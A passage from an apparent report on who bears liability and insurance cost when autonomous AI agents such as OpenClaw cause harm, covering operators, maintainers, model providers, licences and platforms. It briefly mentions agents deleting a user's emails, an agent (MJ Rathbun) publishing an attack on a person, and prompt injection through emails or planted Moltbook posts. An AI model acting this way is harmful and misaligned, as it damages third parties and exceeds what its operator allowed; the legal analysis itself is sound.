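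Operators also decide whether to run an agent at all, which economists call the level of activity. With the precaution, the agent in the example costs society $2,500 a year, $2,000 for care and $500 in remaining expected harm. Under negligence, a rich and careful operator pays only the $2,000, and so would run an agent worth $2,200 to them even though that is less than its cost to society. Strict liability corrects this by also charging the operator for the accidents that care does not prevent. Neither rule deters the operator with $50,000 from running an agent without the precaution if it is worth $600 a year to them, because they expect to pay only $500 of the $5,000 in expected harm.

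The model assumes that people know the odds and consider only their own money. Real operators don't know the odds, and many take care because they would be ashamed to harm a customer or would lose the business. The model still gives good reason to doubt that the threat of damages will be enough to make small operators careful, but it doesn't predict how many will be careless.

### Insurance requirements and liability for the makers

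A law could require every operator to buy insurance. A fair premium for $500,000 of cover would equal the expected harm, which is $5,000 a year without the precaution and $500 with it. If the insurer can check for the precaution, the operator will spend $2,000 on it to save $4,500 in premiums. Operators with few assets have little reason to buy this cover voluntarily. For the operator with $50,000 in assets, nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the client.

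*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) explains how the requirement can also backfire. An insurer that cannot observe care has to charge careful and careless operators the same price, so a fully insured operator gains nothing by being careful. In the example, everyone would pay $5,000, and someone whose agent is worth $4,000 a year would give it up, even though it would be well worth running with the precaution.

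Insurers could check some of the precautions that matter for agents, for example by confirming that a database account is read-only or asking for the findings of OpenClaw's security audit. They could not easily find out whether an operator reads approval prompts before accepting them. Requiring operators to have a minimum amount of money would avoid this difficulty, but it would exclude nearly every hobbyist, including those willing to pay for the expected harm.

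Another approach is to make a richer party liable for the operator's accidents. According to Shavell, this improves care most directly when that party can observe what the injurer does and insist on precautions. A model provider partly meets these conditions, since it processes the text of every request an agent sends to its model and can refuse to serve a customer. But it usually can't tell what an agent's database account allows it to do, and it would probably recover the cost of accidents by charging careful and careless customers alike.

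Maintainers are a poorer source of compensation. OpenClaw's foundation depends on donations, so a large judgment could close the project without paying the victim in full. But maintainers can build a safer default once and protect everyone who installs it. Suppose a new default costs $50,000 to build and lowers the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 operators. It would prevent one such loss a year on average, which easily justifies the cost of building it. If it also causes each operator $10 worth of inconvenience a year, though, that adds up to $1 million a year, twice the loss it prevents, and the default is no longer worthwhile.

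A court could also divide the loss, assigning, say, 60% of the $500,000 to the operator and 40% to the model provider. The operator would then owe $300,000 and the provider $200,000, but the operator has only $50,000. If each party is liable only for its own share, the client remains $250,000 short. Under joint and several liability, which some American states apply, the client can collect the shortfall from the provider.

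Neither version makes this operator more careful, because the most they can lose is still $50,000. But sharing the loss gives the provider a reason to reduce the risk. An automatic check that cost the provider $100 a year per operator and halved the 1% risk would save it $1,000 in expected payments.

### Herbosch's proposal and its critics

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) applies this kind of economics to AI and concludes that the law needs refinement more than replacement. It argues that people who did not choose to deal with an agent should be able to claim against both its developer and its deployer (whoever puts it to use). These people often don't know the agent exists, so leaving the loss with them would not make anyone more careful.

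In this scheme, developers would be strictly liable, which would encourage them to improve their agents and explain the agents' limits. Deployers would owe a duty of care that rises with how freely and knowledgeably they chose to rely on the agent. For a simple tool with thorough warnings, that duty would come close to strict liability. OpenClaw's many security pages would therefore probably raise its operators' duty of care, although a beginner could still argue that the system was too complicated for them to make a well-informed choice.

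Herbosch makes an exception where much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer and deployer. Making those two pay for all the harm could discourage useful work, so society should cover part of the cost through subsidies or an insurance scheme. The article treats everyone who supplies the agent as a single developer, but maintainers give OpenClaw away and capture little of its value, while a model provider charges for each use. The case for strict liability is therefore much stronger against model providers than against maintainers.

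Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue instead that agents come to resemble services more than products as they become more autonomous, so negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit them better. The person who delegates a task could be liable for carelessly choosing an unsuitable agent or for failing to supervise it. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to answer comments without asking, would be an obvious candidate for a negligent supervision claim.

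Gabison and Xian also present the case for provider liability. Users may be unable to detect or repair a fault in a model, so the provider may be able to prevent accidents at the lowest cost. But providers cannot anticipate every use and do not want risks that they cannot measure. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users divide these risks by contract, once legislators and courts have settled who owes what.

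For the losses in this report, that solution is weak because the injured person is often not a party to the contract. A victim who relies on the operator's negligence may also find that the operator has no money. Herbosch's scheme deals better with both problems, but careful operators would pay more for models because of careless operators.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* proposes a scale of autonomy for AI agents, modelled on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, that would help decide who is liable. A car's manufacturer largely determines how much the car can do by itself, whereas an OpenClaw operator can switch off approval prompts in a minute. A self-hosted agent's place on the scale would therefore depend on its settings at the time of the accident, and the operator may be the only one who can prove what they were.

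### Suing maintainers and model providers in the United States

The EU's new product rules exempt free software supplied outside a commercial activity. American law has no equally clear exemption, but a claim against unpaid maintainers would face several obstacles. For product liability to apply, as Herbosch summarises it, the developer must have sold the product, and a defect must have caused harm while the product was unaltered. OpenClaw's maintainers do not sell it, and by the time an installation causes harm, skills, plugins and the agent's own edits have often changed it considerably. Product liability also does not cover purely economic loss, such as the value of a cancelled booking.

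A negligence claim against the maintainers doesn't require a sale. The claim would be strongest for a mistake that operators had no realistic way to notice, such as the reverse-proxy flaw that let strangers past the login. It would be weaker for the decision to let agents run commands without approval, because the maintainers documented that behavior and operators can change it.

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects unpaid volunteers for a non-profit from liability for ordinary negligence in that work. It does not protect the non-profit itself or volunteers who were grossly negligent. It is unclear whether someone who submits a single code change counts as a volunteer for OpenClaw's foundation. The proxy flaw predates the foundation, so the people who wrote that code were not volunteering for a non-profit at the time.

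Model providers are easier to sue, since they charge for their models, which operators usually can't alter. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed. She also let a claim continue against Google as a component supplier, because the complaint alleged that Google had played a substantial part in building its model into the product. Selling access to a model that an operator later connects to OpenClaw involves much less participation. OpenAI comes closer to substantial participation than its competitors because it employs Steinberger and donates to the foundation, though neither fact proves that it helped design a particular agent.

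The claimant would still have to show that the model was defective. For a design defect, American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The claimant could cite the large gap between models in the prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, which suggests that greater resistance is technically possible. The provider would reply that the test used coding programs, not OpenClaw, and that the operator chose to let strangers' emails reach an agent with a database password.

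### What licences and terms of service decide

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence. The standard text, reproduced in SPDX's *MIT License*, provides the software "as is" and excludes liability for any claim "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". An operator accepts these terms in exchange for permission to use the code. If OpenClaw deletes the operator's own emails, as it did Yue's, the disclaimer will usually defeat a claim against the maintainers. However, courts may refuse to enforce it in cases of gross negligence, and some countries restrict such terms for consumers.

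The disclaimer doesn't bind an injured stranger, who never accepted the licence. The person removed from the gym's waiting list could therefore sue the maintainers despite it, but would face all the obstacles of a claim without a contract. The disclaimer may still affect who finally pays, because if an operator compensates a stranger and then seeks a contribution from the maintainers, the maintainers could use the disclaimer against the operator.

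Model providers also protect themselves against claims from their customers. Loyal Agents, a research project that compared providers' consumer terms in April 2026, found that xAI makes the user responsible, supplies its service "as is" and caps its own liability. Companies often base such caps on what the customer has paid. If the cap equals one year's fees, an operator who spends $100 a month could recover at most $1,200. Loyal Agents notes that a company selling agents built on these models can promise its customers more protection. An operator who assembles an agent from free software has no seller to offer that protection.

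Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit customers from using its services to gain unauthorised access to a system or to deceive anyone. They permit automated access only through a paid API or with explicit permission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* adds guidelines for agents, and a company team monitors for violations. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who breaks these rules, but a stranger such as Shambaugh normally has no right to sue over the breach because he is not a party to the agreement.

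GitHub comes closest to naming a responsible person. Its terms of service allow "machine accounts" for automated work if a human sets up the account, accepts the terms, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. But an email address can be anonymous, so the rule may make someone responsible without identifying them.

Moltbook, the social network for agents, could likewise make people responsible in its terms for the agents they register, but such a rule would not fit every accident. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that researchers at Wiz found an exposed key to Moltbook's database in early 2026. Anyone with the key could read private messages between agents and change the posts that thousands of agents read and acted on. If an attacker had used the key to plant instructions, an operator could reasonably have blamed the platform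 for much of the harm.

### What insurers cover

An agent's risks fall under several business insurance policies. Li, an actuary, assigns a leaked login to cyber insurance, which covers data breaches and break-ins, and a settlement offer sent to the wrong person to errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. If two agents on Moltbook exchange details about their operators' clients, either policy might apply. By the same reasoning, the solo developer would need errors-and-omissions cover for the mistaken cancellations and cyber cover for the stolen records.

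Many small firms have only general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, damage to physical property and some other wrongs, including defamation. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can use them to remove all cover for harm arising from generative AI, or only the part that includes defamation. The standard policy already did not count electronic data as physical property, so the exclusions change little for a firm whose agent deletes a database, but they matter a lot if the agent defames someone. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that also applies to errors-and-omissions policies, the kind a solo developer needs most.

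Household policies offer hobbyists even less protection. A typical American policy excludes business activities and covers accidental injuries and damage to physical property, so it probably would not pay if an agent cancelled a stranger's booking. Some insurers sell an extension that covers defamation, which might have helped MJ Rathbun's operator, but the operator would have had to reveal their identity to the insurer to make a claim.

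Insurers have reason to be cautious about covering agents. Li points out that agents behave unpredictably and leave little record of what they did, which makes it hard to establish what happened after a loss such as Yue's, let alone price the next one. Many losses may also occur at once, because a fault in a popular model could affect all its users on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon warned in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but not thousands of losses from one provider's mistake.

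The intrusions that AI laboratories disclosed in 2026, such as the one at Hugging Face, strengthen this concern. They are poor evidence about small operators, though, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, whereas the solo developer's agent answers support emails. An insurer that responded by excluding all AI from coverage would treat both cases alike. It also could not reward precautions with lower premiums, which is the main way insurance could make operators more careful.

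Since 2025 the Canadian company Armilla has offered specialist policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. These policies work for a company with a stable product but are harder to apply to an agent that can rewrite its own instructions and whose software changes several times a month.

### Who can stop an anonymous operator

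Liability deters operators less when victims are unlikely to identify them, much as it does when operators can't pay damages. Suppose the operator in the worked example has $1 million, but a victim has only a 20% chance of identifying them. Under negligence, the expected liability for skipping the precaution falls from $5,000 to $1,000. The precaution costs $2,000, so the operator again skips it. The operator would take it only if the chance of identification exceeded 40%. Compulsory insurance would not help unless somebody checked that the operator had bought it. A company that supplies an essential part of the agent could check this, and could also stop the agent after a complaint.

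Model providers can cut off large groups of operators. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026), Anthropic acted in February 2026 against people running OpenClaw through ordinary Claude subscriptions, which cost about a tenth as much as the API. According to Corsummit, subscriptions stopped covering such tools on 5 April. Boris Cherny of Anthropic gave a commercial reason, saying the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

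The episode also shows that one company has limited power over operators. They could keep using Claude by paying full price, and TBPN Digest reports that OpenAI continued to let its subscribers use third-party agents. A harmful operator cut off by one company may switch to a competitor.

MJ Rathbun's operator already used several providers' models and, if suspended by one, could have switched to another without opening a new account. Providers could share lists of suspended customers, but an innocent operator might then lose access everywhere because of one company's mistake. These lists also would not affect someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

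A hosting company can do more, because shutting down a rented server stops the agent whatever model it uses. The operator can move to another host, but has to rebuild the installation or restore a copy. An agent on a home computer has no host to shut it down. The internet provider could disconnect the household, which would also cut off everyone else who lives there.

In the Rathbun case, GitHub was probably in the best position to act. The agent submitted its code through a GitHub account, and its blog ran on GitHub's free web hosting. By suspending the account and removing the site, GitHub could have stopped the submissions and taken down the attack without finding the operator or knowing which model the agent was using. The agent could have started again under another name, but it would have lost its audience and the links to its posts.

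GitHub had little legal reason to do so. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users publish, even after a complaint. A platform also has to judge whether a complaint is genuine, and people who want to silence a critic could abuse a quick removal process. Suspending an account until its owner replies is easier to justify when software runs the account. The person responsible loses some automated work during the suspension but can still speak through their own account.
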